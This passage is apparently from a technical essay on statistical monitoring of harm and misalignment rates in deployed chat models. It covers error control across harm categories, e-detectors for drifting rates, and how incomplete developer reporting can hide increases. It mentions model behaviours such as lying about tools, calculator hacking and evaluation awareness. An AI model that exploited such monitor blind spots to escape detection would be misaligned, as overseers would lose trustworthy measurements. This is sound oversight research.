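where $t(i)$ is now 1 plus the number of earlier p-values between $\lambda$ and $\tau$. A p-value below $\lambda$ suggests a real problem, and one above $\tau$ suggests a category comfortably within tolerance, so neither moves the sequence along. With $\lambda = 0.16$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the first category gets a level of about 0.019, which is lower than under alpha-spending. But if the first 19 categories are all exactly at their tolerated rates, only about 12 of them count, and the 20th gets about 0.00012 instead of 0.000076.

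Fischer and colleagues compared these methods on 5,000 p-values from the mouse project that Tian and Ramdas had used, with the FWER limit set at 20%. The table shows the number of rejections when the shares decline in proportion to $1/i^{1.1}$.

| Method | What it recovers | Dependence allowed | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Nothing | Any | 1,404 |
| Closed alpha-spending | Places of rejected hypotheses | Any | 1,426 |
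| Online fallback | Levels of rejected hypotheses | Any | 1,426 |
| ADDIS-spending | Places of very small and very large p-values | Independent, or dependent only within a known distance | 1,459 |
| Closed ADDIS-spending | As ADDIS, plus places of nearby rejected hypotheses | As ADDIS | 1,465 |

The best method finds only 4% more than the simplest, even though more than a quarter of these hypotheses were rejected, which gives the methods plenty to recover. A monitor with one or two bad categories would gain less from recovering rejected hypotheses, though ADDIS could still benefit from categories far below their tolerated rates.

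### Does ADDIS suit harm categories?

The condition on dependence is a serious obstacle. ADDIS lets one p-value influence the level of the next test, which is safe if the two are independent, but harm categories share graded turns. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath, 2025) gives an example with two positively correlated test statistics and both null hypotheses true. When the first p-value is small, the second is more likely to be small too. An adaptive method uses none of its error allowance on the small first p-value, so it tests the second at a higher level than it otherwise would, even though a false rejection is already more likely, and error control is no longer guaranteed.

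Tian and Ramdas have a version for local dependence, in which p-values may depend on recent predecessors but not on older ones. A monitor could treat the 20 categories of one release as a batch and assume that different releases, with different graded turns, are independent. The method makes the worst-case assumption about every earlier category in the same batch and counts each one against the error allowance. It can recover part of that allowance only from past releases or, in the closed version, also from alarms within the batch.

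The p-values must also be what Tian and Ramdas call uniformly conservative. For example, if a true null hypothesis has a p-value below 0.6, that p-value must be at least as likely to lie between 0.3 and 0.6 as below 0.3. Tests based on small counts can violate this condition. With 5 expected incidents, the possible p-values include 0.735 and 0.875 but nothing in between. Every p-value below a cut-off of 0.8 is therefore at most 0.735, but at the tolerated rate the condition allows at most a 92% chance that a p-value below the cut-off is that low. The monitor can avoid the problem by choosing a cut-off that is itself a possible p-value, such as 0.735.

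Jankovic and colleagues handle dependence by replacing the yes-or-no indicator for each earlier p-value with a weight that converges to a constant as the sample grows, so the test levels hardly depend on chance in large samples. They compute the weight by simulating much smaller samples from the fitted data and measuring how often the resulting p-value is above $\lambda$. Their guarantee holds under any dependence, but only in the limit of large samples, for a finite number of hypotheses, and when the sample size does not depend on the results.

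This approach works poorly for rare incidents. A common default for the smaller sample is the square root of the original size, or 316 turns for an original sample of 100,000. A sample that small contains an incident only about 1.6% of the time at the tolerated rate and 3.1% at the harmful rate, so the two rates are hard to distinguish. For categories measured on the same traffic, alpha-spending, its closed version and fallback look like the safer choices.

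### Leaving room for categories that do not exist yet

E-values make it possible to add a harm category without undoing earlier rejections. Fischer and Ramdas observe that a plain average of e-values is not predictable, as the example of hate and calculator hacking illustrates. They replace it with a weighted sum, with weights fixed in advance, that is valid under any dependence among the e-values. Earlier rejections stand because later hypotheses can only add nonnegative terms to the sum.

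A variant of their scheme suits a monitor whose evidence also changes from turn to turn. Give each category, present or future, a fixed weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Let $e_i(t)$ be the evidence about category $i$ after turn $t$, and let it equal 1 until the category exists. For a set $I$ of categories, define

$$M_I(t) = 1 + \sum_{i \in I} w_i\,\bigl(e_i(t) - 1\bigr).$$

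In betting terms, the sceptic divides one dollar among all the categories, including future ones, and keeps each stake in cash until its category exists. For the test of $I$, the stakes on categories outside $I$ stay in cash throughout. The sceptic's total wealth in this test, including cash, is $M_I$, which starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If every category in $I$ is within tolerance and the bets are fair or unfavourable given the combined record, $M_I$ does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The local test rejects as soon as $M_I$ reaches 20, and the rejection stands even if $M_I$ falls later.

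The results of these tests can be predicted. Suppose $M_I$ reaches 20 today, and let $J$ be any set of categories created after today. Their evidence today is 1, so they contribute $w_j(1-1) = 0$ to the sum, and $M_{I \cup J}$ is also 20 today. The test of the larger set has therefore rejected too, and because rejections stand, later evidence on $J$ cannot reverse this. If the monitor used only the latest values, the evidence for new categories could fall towards zero and lower the total from 20 to just above 19.

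Closed testing needs every set containing category $i$ to reject. At any moment, the hardest set to reject combines $i$ with all the categories whose evidence is below 1, so the monitor can raise an alarm when

$$e_i \ge 1 + \frac{1}{w_i}\Bigl[\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 + \sum_{j \ne i,\; e_j < 1} w_j(1 - e_j)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the four categories in the e-Holm example each have a weight of 1/8, with the other half of the total weight in reserve. Each alarm then requires an e-value of about 153.5, compared with 58.5 under e-Holm, so the e-values of 100 for lying about tools and 59 for hate are both too low. At the harmful rate, reaching the higher threshold takes about 50,000 more turns. But adding new categories can never raise the threshold above $20 \times 8 = 160$.

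The threshold always lies between about $19/w_i$ and $20/w_i$. The upper figure is the threshold for alpha-spending with the same weights, so the scheme saves at most about 5% of the evidence, or 2,700 turns at the harmful rate. But alpha-spending on each category's peak tolerates delayed labels and other faults in the combined record, which probably matters more for most monitors than saving 2,700 turns.

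### Sharing the weight among releases

The choice of weights matters much more than the choice between these two schemes. A single sequence of shares that declines in proportion to $1/i^2$ treats the first 20 categories very unequally, although all of them are known from the start. It makes more sense to give each release a share and divide it equally among the 20 categories. The table compares the single sequence with two ways of doing this. One gives release $r$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 r^2)$, and the other gives the first release half the total, the second a quarter, and so on. Each cell shows the e-value that guarantees an alarm and, in brackets, the average number of turns needed to reach it at the harmful rate.

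| Release | Single sequence, last category of the release | Shares of $6/(\pi^2 r^2)$ per release | Shares that halve with each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,160 (491,000) | 658 (336,000) | 800 (346,000) |
| 2 | 52,600 (563,000) | 2,630 (408,000) | 1,600 (382,000) |
| 3 | 118,400 (605,000) | 5,920 (450,000) | 3,200 (418,000) |
| 4 | 210,600 (635,000) | 10,530 (480,000) | 6,400 (454,000) |
| 10 | 1,316,000 (730,000) | 65,800 (574,000) | 409,600 (669,000) |

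Halving adds about 36,000 turns to the wait with each release. It gives lower thresholds from the second release to the fifth, and higher ones from the sixth onwards. Tian and Ramdas found a similar trade-off for alpha-spending with normally distributed data. Among shares that decline as a power of $i$, a slower decline lets tests detect more real effects if testing never ends. If testing stops after a known number of hypotheses, a faster decline can be better, because a slower one reserves allowance for tests that never take place.

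The monitor can also reserve empty places in each release for categories discovered partway through. Reserving five alongside the 20 known categories would add only about 12,000 turns to each wait. Retiring an old model does not free its share of the 5% bound, because the bound still covers any false alarm the monitor could have raised about that model.

All these waits assume that the monitor grades enough turns from each release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 but only about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. If the monitor grades one turn per conversation, 200,000 conversations are too few to reach any threshold in the table when the rate doubles from 5 to 10, though a larger increase takes far fewer turns.

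### The incidents that prompted the category

A monitor usually creates a harm category because somebody has noticed a cluster of incidents. Treating those incidents as the first evidence biases the count, because they are the reason the category exists.

Suppose a model has 200 untracked quirks, each occurring independently at a rate of exactly 5 incidents per 100,000 turns. In a sample of 100,000 turns, a quirk chosen in advance has about a 0.2% chance of appearing 13 times or more. There is about a 33% chance that at least one of the 200 does, and a reviewer is likely to notice that one. If the monitor then creates a category for it and counts the 13 incidents, the doubling test starts at about 55 instead of 1, even though the quirk's true rate is within tolerance.

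Fischer and Ramdas explain that past data may shape the choice of hypothesis and the design of its test, provided that the e-value remains valid given those data. Calculating the e-value from the same data requires knowing how it behaves once the data have led someone to propose the hypothesis. Usually nobody knows this, so statisticians collect fresh, independent data for the test. In a harm monitor, the evidence for a new category therefore starts at 1 and uses only turns that played no part in discovering the category.

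Starting again delays detection when the problem is real. If the quirk occurs at the harmful rate, the monitor needs about 208,000 more turns on average to build the evidence back up to 55. One way to reduce this delay is to let user complaints prompt the new category and test it on the random sample, as long as the complaints concern conversations outside the sample. The monitor can also set aside some conversations and grade them only after it has defined the new category. It should leave them ungraded for every category until then, because labels for hate in those conversations might contain information about a related new category.

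Redefining a harm category also creates a new hypothesis. If reviewers rewrite the grader's instructions after reading flagged turns, those turns are no longer fresh data for testing the revised category. The forecasting method of Williams and colleagues separates discovery from measurement in roughly the way this requires. Before release, the developer generates the new model's replies to past conversations and audits them for new misbehaviour. It then finalises the graders' instructions and, after release, applies them to real traffic.

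### OpenAI's test for new kinds of misbehaviour

An online method can test a new category only after someone has found it. The 5% error budget in the OpenAI study covers the chance that nobody finds a new category that exists. Before looking at the traffic from GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that it contained no new kind of misalignment at or above a threshold rate, which came to 2.86 per 100,000 turns. They also registered a procedure for finding candidates and deciding whether each was really new.

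The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If there were at most 10 new kinds, and the audit finds every kind that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, the researchers could conclude that none occurred at or above the threshold. The audit could still have missed a new kind as rare as evaluation awareness, at 2.2 per 100,000.

Allowing for 100 new kinds instead of 10 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption of a perfect audit matters far more. If the audit had a 10% chance of overlooking a kind that occurred 10 times or more, the chance of missing a given new kind at the threshold rate would be about 10%, twice what is allowed for all the new kinds together. When Williams and colleagues audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 after the fact, they did find calculator hacking. They describe this as limited evidence from one relatively common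 behaviour.

This budget covers only misses, so limiting false alarms as well requires a separate budget. When the audit reports a new kind of harm, the monitor can add it to the list, set its evidence to 1, give it a share of the reserve, and then test it on turns the audit has not used.

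## When harm rates drift or jump

The waiting times so far assume that a category's rate stays constant while the monitor collects evidence, but the rates measured in ChatGPT change. A changing rate affects what counts as a false alarm. A problem that starts late is also harder to detect, because evidence from months of safe operation counts against an alarm.

### How much the rates move

Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with less than half the median sample size. They expressed each change as a ratio, so a doubling and a halving both count as a factor of two. The typical category varied more within a deployment than from one model to the next, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. The rate for hate rose from 11 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, then roughly halved with the next model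 and roughly doubled with the one after. The self-harm rate stayed between 3.7 and 5.6.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. With about 200,000 conversations per model, the study had somewhere between 14,000 and 50,000 a week. A category with 5 incidents per 100,000 turns would have about one or two incidents in a typical week, so its measured rate could easily double or halve with no change in the model. Chance doesn't explain the variation in fabricated facts, which would number about 70 a week with GPT-5.2.

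The real causes are hard to separate. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI changes the system prompt, and that conversations also change over time for reasons including new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons. The incident rate can therefore change even when the model stays the same, because people start asking it for different things.

### What "within tolerance" means for a moving rate

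Write $\theta_t$ for the chance that turn $t$ contains an incident, given everything in the record before it, and $\tau$ for the tolerated rate. If $\theta_t$ moves, a monitor could test any of these claims:

- the ceiling claim, that $\theta_t \le \tau$ at every turn;
- the average claim, that the average of $\theta_t$ over a stated period, such as a quarter, is at most $\tau$;
- the no-change claim, that $\theta_t$ is the same now as it was at the start.

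The e-process guarantee holds for the ceiling claim because, when that claim is true, no turn offers the sceptic a favourable bet. The guarantee still holds if the rate drifts between 1 and 5 per 100,000, jumps at each system update or changes in response to earlier incidents. Timans and colleagues prove this for graded losses without assuming that the observations are independent.

They also tested it on data that shift over time. In one experiment, an image classifier flagged unfamiliar pictures as their share rose in steps. In another, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images labeled images from the following five years, in order. A third used about 12,000 recordings from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. The tolerated error rate and the false-alarm limit were both 10%. Comparing the running average of the errors with the tolerated rate gave quick alarms but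 too many false ones. The betting tests stayed within the false-alarm limit but took longer, and the product of bets was the fastest of them.

The tolerated rate in those experiments was 2,000 times the one in the running example, so the delays are weak evidence of how long detection would take for rare harms. The false-alarm limit is a theorem and holds for any tolerated rate. But it covers one test at a time, and Timans and colleagues do not correct for running many tests in parallel. A monitor with 20 categories still needs Bonferroni, Holm or closed testing.

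Rejecting the ceiling claim shows only that the rate was too high at some point. If a category's rate was 12 incidents per 100,000 turns in week 3 and has been 2 since, an alarm in week 4 is correct even though the problem is over. Reporting the recent rate next to the alarm would be sensible.

The guarantee fails for the average claim. Suppose the monitor grades 100,000 turns a week, and a category has a rate of 8 per 100,000 in week one and 2 in week two. The average over the two weeks is exactly 5. The expected evidence in the doubling test is about

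$$e^{8-5} \approx 20 \ \text{ after week one,} \qquad e^{8-5}\,e^{2-5} = 1 \ \text{ after week two.}$$

After week one, the expected value is 20 times the limit for an e-value. The chance of an alarm during that week is about 18%, and the alarm would be correct if the monitor is testing the ceiling claim but false if it is testing the average claim.

The order of the weeks matters. If the rate is 2 in the first week and 8 in the second, the expected evidence falls to 0.05 and then returns to 1. If the rates follow a fixed schedule and their running average never exceeds 5, the doubling test still has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. That limit can fail when the average stays within 5 only because of low-rate weeks still to come.

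A team concerned with the quarterly average can test the total count once at the end of the quarter, with an ordinary p-value. Or it can keep testing continuously and raise the tolerated rate in the test to 8, the worst weekly rate it will accept. Raising the tolerated rate means the test needs much more data. Distinguishing a rate of 10 from 8 takes about 1.3 million turns on average, compared with 155,000 for distinguishing 10 from 5.

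The no-change claim is a poor fit for harm monitoring, though it is the usual subject of change detection, the branch of statistics that looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. A category that rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 has changed but is still within tolerance, while one that has been at 20 since release is a serious problem even though it hasn't changed. If typical rates move from week to week, the no-change claim is also nearly always false, and alarms against it would be correct but useless. The ceiling claim seems the best of the three, and from here on a category is within tolerance if it satisfies that claim.

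### Quiet months count against an alarm

The doubling test remains valid when rates drift, but it can become very slow. At the tolerated rate, each 100,000 turns change the logarithm of the evidence by an average of

$$5 \ln 2 - 5 \approx -1.53 .$$

After a million quiet turns the logarithm is at about −15.3, so the sceptic's dollar has shrunk to less than a millionth of a dollar. If the rate then doubles, the evidence has to make up all that lost ground before it can start towards 20:

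$$\frac{15.3 + 3.0}{1.93} \times 100{,}000 \approx 950{,}000 \text{ turns.}$$

A doubling on the day of release takes 155,000. At 100,000 turns a week, the later problem goes unnoticed for more than nine weeks.

The safer a category has been, the longer a rise in its harm rate takes to detect. After a million turns at 2 incidents per 100,000, a jump to 10 per 100,000 takes about 2 million turns to detect. Timans and colleagues describe this effect more generally, with a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to how late the change comes.

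Their own betting rule avoids part of the loss because it bets nothing while the average score so far is below the tolerated level. The sceptic then keeps the dollar through the quiet months. But the average responds slowly to a change. After a million turns at 2 per 100,000, the rate must stay at 10 per 100,000 for 600,000 turns before the overall average passes 5 and betting resumes. Timans and colleagues suggest using a sliding window of recent data. With a window of 100,000 turns, the average passes 5 after about 37,500 turns, though a short window also reacts more to chance clusters.

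Using a window to set the size of the bets is safe, because bets may depend on any part of the past record. But dropping old turns from the evidence itself amounts to giving the sceptic a fresh dollar after every run of losses, which the 5% limit does not allow for.

### Starting a new bet every week

A better remedy is to give the sceptic one dollar and spread it over many possible starting times. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, write the evidence after week $t$ as

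$$E_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_j \prod_{s=j}^{t} L_s \;+\; \sum_{j > t} w_j .$$

Here $L_s$ is the factor by which the turns of week $s$ multiply the evidence, and $w_j$ is the share of the dollar set aside for a bet that starts in week $j$. The shares sum to at most 1. The first sum is the current value of the bets that have started, and the second is the cash held back for later bets. If every turn is a fair or unfavourable bet, the total does not grow on average. $E_t$ is therefore an e-process, and the monitor can use it in Bonferroni's method, Holm's method or closed testing without losing FWER control.

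A bet that starts in week 11 carries no losses from the first ten weeks, but its stake is small. With the shares of $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ that Tian and Ramdas used for alpha-spending, the week-11 bet gets about 1/199 of the dollar, so it has to grow about 3,980-fold to reach the usual alarm threshold of 20. At the harmful rate, that takes about 430,000 turns instead of 950,000. With the shares of $1/\{j(j+1)\}$ in Dandapanthula and Ramdas's own example, it takes about 410,000.

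The table compares three ways of placing the dollar. Each figure is the average number of turns at the harmful rate before an alarm in one category, ignoring overshoot.

| Quiet weeks before the rate doubles | One bet, placed at release | Shares of $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ | 52 equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155,000 | 181,000 | 360,000 |
| 10 | 950,000 | 429,000 | 360,000 |
| 51 | 4,200,000 | 590,000 | 360,000 |

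A Bonferroni correction for 20 categories raises every figure by 155,000 turns. Declining shares still seem worthwhile, because they lengthen the wait by only 26,000 turns if the problem is there from the start and shorten it by millions if the problem arrives after a year.

New bets should start weekly, or at a similar interval, rather than at every turn. If a new bet started at every turn with shares of $1/\{j(j+1)\}$, the first bet would take half the dollar, and after a million turns only about a millionth would be left for new bets.

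Equal shares do best late in the year, but a monitor that divides the dollar into 52 shares has nothing left for week 53. If it keeps running and the rate doubles at the start of week 101, the average wait is over 4 million turns.

### Why no monitor with FWER control stays alert for ever

Declining shares make the wait slightly longer each week, and equal shares stop working after the last one. No other choice of shares avoids both problems, because any record that a doubled rate could produce over the next 400,000 turns could also occur, with some small probability, at the tolerated rate. If a monitor has at least an even chance of catching a doubling within 400,000 turns, however long it has been running, it also has at least some fixed minimum risk of a false alarm in every such stretch. Even if that risk is tiny, a false alarm is certain over an unlimited number of stretches.

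Engineers who monitor factory processes have long accepted this. They usually don't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and instead require a long average run length (ARL), the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. With an ARL of 1,040 weeks, the first false alarm would come after about 20 years on average if harm rates didn't change.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the two goals are incompatible, because any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FWER of one. When nothing ever changes, a finite expected time to the first alarm means that an alarm is certain to come eventually. If the user stops at that alarm, every alarm raised so far is false. A longer finite ARL delays the false alarm but does not make it less likely. Conversely, a procedure with an FWER of at most 5% has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm when nothing changes,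 so its ARL is infinite.

A long ARL can also hide a high risk of an early false alarm. If the risk is the same every week and the ARL is 52 weeks, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is about 64%. If the risk varies from week to week, it can be high early on even when the ARL is much longer. For example, a procedure that raises a false alarm in week 1 half the time, and otherwise in week 2,080, has an ARL of about 1,040 weeks.

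### E-detectors

Most of the older methods for controlling the ARL assume that the monitor knows the distribution of the data before the change. That is a poor fit for a harm category, where the monitor knows only a ceiling. The *e-detector* of Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, removes the assumption. An e-detector is a nonnegative process $M_t$ that starts at zero and satisfies

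$$\mathbb{E}[M_T] \le \mathbb{E}[T]$$

for every stopping time $T$, as long as nothing has changed. An e-process may never exceed 1 on average, while an e-detector may grow by 1 for each unit of time. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $b$, the ARL is at least $b$.

There are two standard ways to build one, both much older than the name:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_t = \max(M_{t-1},\, 1)\,L_t .$$

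The left-hand rule is called Shiryaev–Roberts. In betting terms, a new sceptic arrives every week with a fresh dollar, and $M_t$ is the sceptics' total wealth. The right-hand rule, CUSUM, tracks only the wealth of the most successful sceptic. Under both rules, there is always a recent bet with no past losses. Each sceptic starts with a full dollar rather than a share of one, so the stake against a new problem is the same in week 500 as in week 1.

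Shin and colleagues tested the idea on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They took the team's winning or losing margin in each game from 2010 to 2018 and asked when its average had risen from −1 or less to above 1. The margins are whole numbers whose spread varies from season to season, so they are hard to model well. The e-detector required only a generous limit of 80 points on any margin. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, it raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team.

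E-detectors also rule out the lopsided procedure with a 50% risk in week 1. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the time $T_b$ of the first alarm satisfies

$$\Pr(T_b \le \sigma) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{b}$$

for any stopping time $\sigma$ when nothing has changed. With $b = 1{,}040$ weeks, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.1% in the first week and 5% in the first year. The converse is true as well: any alarm rule that satisfies this inequality comes from some e-detector with a threshold of $b$. A bare ARL requirement is weaker. Ramdas constructs a control chart that meets the ARL target exactly but breaks the inequality. The chart is better than any e-detector rule at catching a change at the very first observation, and in the worst case slower to catch one after that.

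Ramdas allows a monitor to measure time with a "clock" that advances only when it collects data, rather than by the calendar. A monitor that grades 300,000 turns one month and none the next could advance its clock once per 100,000 graded turns, so the idle month would use none of the allowance.

### Error over patience

An ARL describes a world in which nothing ever goes wrong. With 20 categories, a monitor also needs a limit on false alarms about hate after lying about tools has really got worse. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a measure for this called *error over patience*. For familywise errors, it is

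$$\sup \frac{\Pr(\text{at least one false alarm on the list at time } T)}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where the supremum covers every stopping time $T$ with a finite expected value and every pattern of changes. "Patience" is the expected length of the monitoring. If error over patience is at most $\beta$ and the monitor expects to run for at most $B$ weeks, the chance of a false alarm on the final list is at most $\beta B$.

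To keep this chance at 5% over an expected 52 weeks, the monitor needs

$$\beta = \frac{0.05}{52} \approx 0.00096 \text{ per week.}$$

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that it is enough to run one e-detector per category and raise an alarm when one reaches $K/\beta$, where $K$ is the number of categories, a procedure they call e-d-Bonferroni. The threshold is 20,800 for 20 categories. If the monitor places a new bet each week, it raises an alarm about 515,000 turns after a harm rate doubles, whether the doubling happens in week 1 or week 500. The categories may depend on each other, but each e-detector must be valid on the combined record, as e-Holm also requires.

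Fifty-two equal shares under a Bonferroni correction need the same growth as the e-detector, 400 × 52 = 20,800, and keep the FWER at 5%. So if monitoring will definitely stop after a year, a true familywise guarantee is possible with no loss. The e-detector is better only if monitoring may continue past a year. It is as sensitive in week 53 as it was before, but the bound on the error keeps growing by about 0.1 percentage points a week and reaches 100% after 20 years.

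The bound uses the *expected* length of monitoring, so it can understate the chance of a false alarm for models monitored longer than average. If a developer withdraws half its models after 2 weeks and the other half after 102, the expected length is 52 weeks and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, but the chance for the long-lived models alone could be as high as 10%.

The theorem covers only the alarms on the list when monitoring stops, and a category can drop off that list if its evidence falls. It also assumes that each category changes at most once, so it doesn't cover a category that gets worse, improves after a fix and then relapses. The monitor can, however, treat the fixed model as a new hypothesis with a new e-detector.

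Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared several rules on 100 simulated streams of normally distributed data over 400 time steps. Some streams changed at step 101. The table gives the chance of any false alarm by step 400 when no stream changed, and the average number of steps it took to get 80% of the changed streams on the list at once.

| Rule | False alarm when nothing changes | Steps to find 80% of 10 changes | Steps to find 80% of 50 changes |
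|---|---|---|---|
| A separate e-detector per stream, no correction for 100 streams | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |

e-d-BH uses the same e-detectors as e-d-Bonferroni but lowers its threshold as more streams show strong evidence. It limits the false discovery rate in relation to the expected length of monitoring. Limiting the share of alarms that are false is a weaker promise than limiting the chance of any false alarm, but the rule detects the changes noticeably faster, especially when half the streams have changed. The top row shows what happens to a monitor that allows for the passage of time but forgets how many categories it is watching.

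### Categories that come and go

All the results above assume a fixed list of streams, but a harm monitor's list changes while its rates drift. SHEREF, in the second row of the table, handles both. Lee, Chen and Li (2025) designed it in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* for networks whose operator can switch sensors on and off during monitoring. Treating each active harm category as a sensor is again an extension of the method.

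At a fixed time $t$, an e-detector has an expected value of at most $t$ if its stream has not changed, so dividing it by $t$ gives an e-value. SHEREF divides every active sensor's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by $t$ and applies a threshold that falls as more sensors show strong evidence. Lee and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$ at every fixed time, even if the sensors depend on each other and on the past. The number of active sensors must have a known cap $K$, and the choice of which sensors to switch on may not depend on future data.

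They also assume that the data's distribution is known before and after the change. This is unrealistic for harm categories, but the method seems to need only a weaker assumption. The e-values remain valid as long as each new factor $L_t$ averages at most 1, given the past, while the category is within tolerance. The doubling test meets this condition under the ceiling claim.

In the main simulation of SHEREF, 100 sensors were active at a time, and a new sensor replaced each one that SHEREF flagged. The limit on the false discovery rate was 5%, and the actual rate never rose above 0.5%. About 24% of the sensors without an alarm had changed, compared with 36% and 54% for two earlier methods. A more sensitive version, which assumes independence over time and positive dependence between sensors, reduced this share to 15%, with a false discovery rate just under 5%.

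The same reasoning gives a familywise version. Lee and colleagues show that the expected e-values of all the unchanged sensors sum to at most $K$. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a category's e-value reaches $K/\alpha$, the expected number of false alarms on the list at any fixed time is at most $\alpha$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is also at most $\alpha$. For a fixed list of categories, Dandapanthula and Ramdas also apply Holm's method, using $t$ divided by the e-detector as a p-value.

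Unlike alpha-spending, this method reserves no alpha for future categories. Only the number of categories active at one time matters, so retiring an old model offsets adding a new one. With at most 20 active categories, an e-detector needs to reach 400 in week 1, 4,000 in week 10 and 20,800 in week 52, which equals the constant threshold of e-d-Bonferroni.

The guarantee applies only at times fixed in advance, so it suits a monitor that publishes its list on a set date, such as the last day of each quarter. It doesn't cover acting on the first alarm, whenever that comes, which most people running a monitor would want to do. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show how much this can matter, using a method by Gandy and Lau that also limits the false discovery rate at each fixed time. When nothing changed, the list contained a false alarm about 5% of the time at steps 100, 200 and 400, as guaranteed. But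 when they stopped each run at its first alarm, 91% of the runs ended in a false one.

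## When the developer decides which incidents are reported

The methods so far use the incident labels as given, but an outside monitor sees only what the developer samples, grades and passes on. The reporting fraction, $r$, is the share of a category's actual incidents that reaches the monitor. It can fall below 1 for ordinary reasons, such as a grader missing subtle cases or a privacy setting keeping some conversations out of the sample. It can also change from month to month without anyone intending it. The calculations below depend on the value of $r$, not on the reason for it.

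### What the test measures when reports are incomplete

Suppose each incident reaches the monitor with probability $r$, independently of the others, and the monitor knows how many turns the reports cover. A category with a true rate of $\theta$ then has a reported rate of $r\theta$. This fraction is an addition to the doubling test and not part of Ramdas and Wang's theory. The test compares the reported rate with the tolerated rate $\tau$, so the hypothesis it actually tests is

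$$r\theta \le \tau, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \theta \le \frac{\tau}{r}.$$

If the developer reports half of its incidents, a monitor that means to tolerate 5 per 100,000 turns in effect tolerates 10.

If a category's true rate doubles from 5 to 10 while the reporting fraction halves from 1 to 0.5, the reported rate stays at 5. With full reporting, the doubling test would raise an alarm after about 155,000 turns on average, but with half the incidents missing it has only about a 4% chance of ever raising one. The 5% bound on false alarms still holds, because missing reports can only lower the evidence, and any alarm about this category would be correct.

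An increase in the share of incidents reported can also cause false alarms. Suppose the developer has always reported half of its incidents, and the monitor knows this and sets the tolerated reported rate at 2.5 per 100,000. The developer then installs a better classifier and starts to report everything. The model has not changed and the true rate is still 5, but the reported rate has doubled, so a test for a doubling from 2.5 raises an alarm after about 310,000 turns on average. Drug surveillance has the same problem when publicity leads people to report more side effects.

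A regulator might prefer to reverse the null hypothesis and make the developer prove that a category is safe. The null hypothesis is then that the rate is at least 10 per 100,000, and rejecting it certifies the category. The evidence of safety after $n$ turns with $k$ incidents is

$$M_n \approx \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k} e^{\,n/20{,}000},$$

so each incident halves it and each turn without one raises it slightly. If the true rate is 10 and the developer reports every incident, this evidence has a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the developer reports half, the reported rate is 5, and the logarithm of the evidence grows by $5 - 5\ln 2 \approx 1.53$ per 100,000 turns. It reaches 20 after about 195,000 turns on average. A category at the harmful rate is then almost certain to pass as safe, although the error limit was 5%.

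Under-reporting therefore makes an alarm test less sensitive and a safety certificate invalid. A monitor with incomplete reports can still trust an alarm if it set the threshold for full reporting, but it can't rely on a certificate or the absence of an alarm to show that the model is safe.

### How large an increase can stay hidden

The monitor may not know the reporting fraction but may be able to say that it lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. A category at its tolerated rate can then have a reported rate as high as $r_{\max}\tau$, so a valid test must tolerate that much. A harmful category may have a reported rate as low as $r_{\min}\theta$. The test can reliably detect the harm only if the second number is larger than the first:

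$$r_{\min}\,\theta > r_{\max}\,\tau \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \frac{\theta}{\tau} > \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}} .$$

No method can beat this limit using the reports alone. Suppose $\theta/\tau$ is at most $r_{\max}/r_{\min}$. Then a category with the true rate $\theta\, r_{\min}/r_{\max}$, which is within tolerance, produces reports at fraction $r_{\max}$ with exactly the same distribution as the harmful category's reports at fraction $r_{\min}$. A valid test raises an alarm about the safe category at most 5% of the time, so it also catches the harmful category at most 5% of the time. More turns, better e-values and closed testing don't change this. Only other information can help, such as a check on the reports themselves.

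The table applies this to a tolerated rate of 5 per 100,000. The last column assumes that the true rate has risen fourfold to 20, that the developer reports at the lowest fraction in the range, and that the monitor has designed its test to detect the resulting reported rate. The averages do not account for overshoot.

| Possible reporting fraction | Increases that can stay hidden | Average turns to detect a fourfold increase |
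|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | None | 24,000 |
| 0.8 to 1 | Up to 1.25-fold | 39,000 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Up to 2-fold | 155,000 |
| 0.3 to 1 | Up to 3.3-fold | 3.2 million |
| 0.25 to 1 | Up to 4-fold | No reliable detection |

If the fraction of incidents reported could be as low as 0.5, a category with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 can have a reported rate of 5, so the monitor may certify only categories whose reported rate is clearly below 5. Certifying a category with a true rate of 2 and complete reporting would then take about 257,000 turns on average, compared with 63,000 if reporting were known to be complete.

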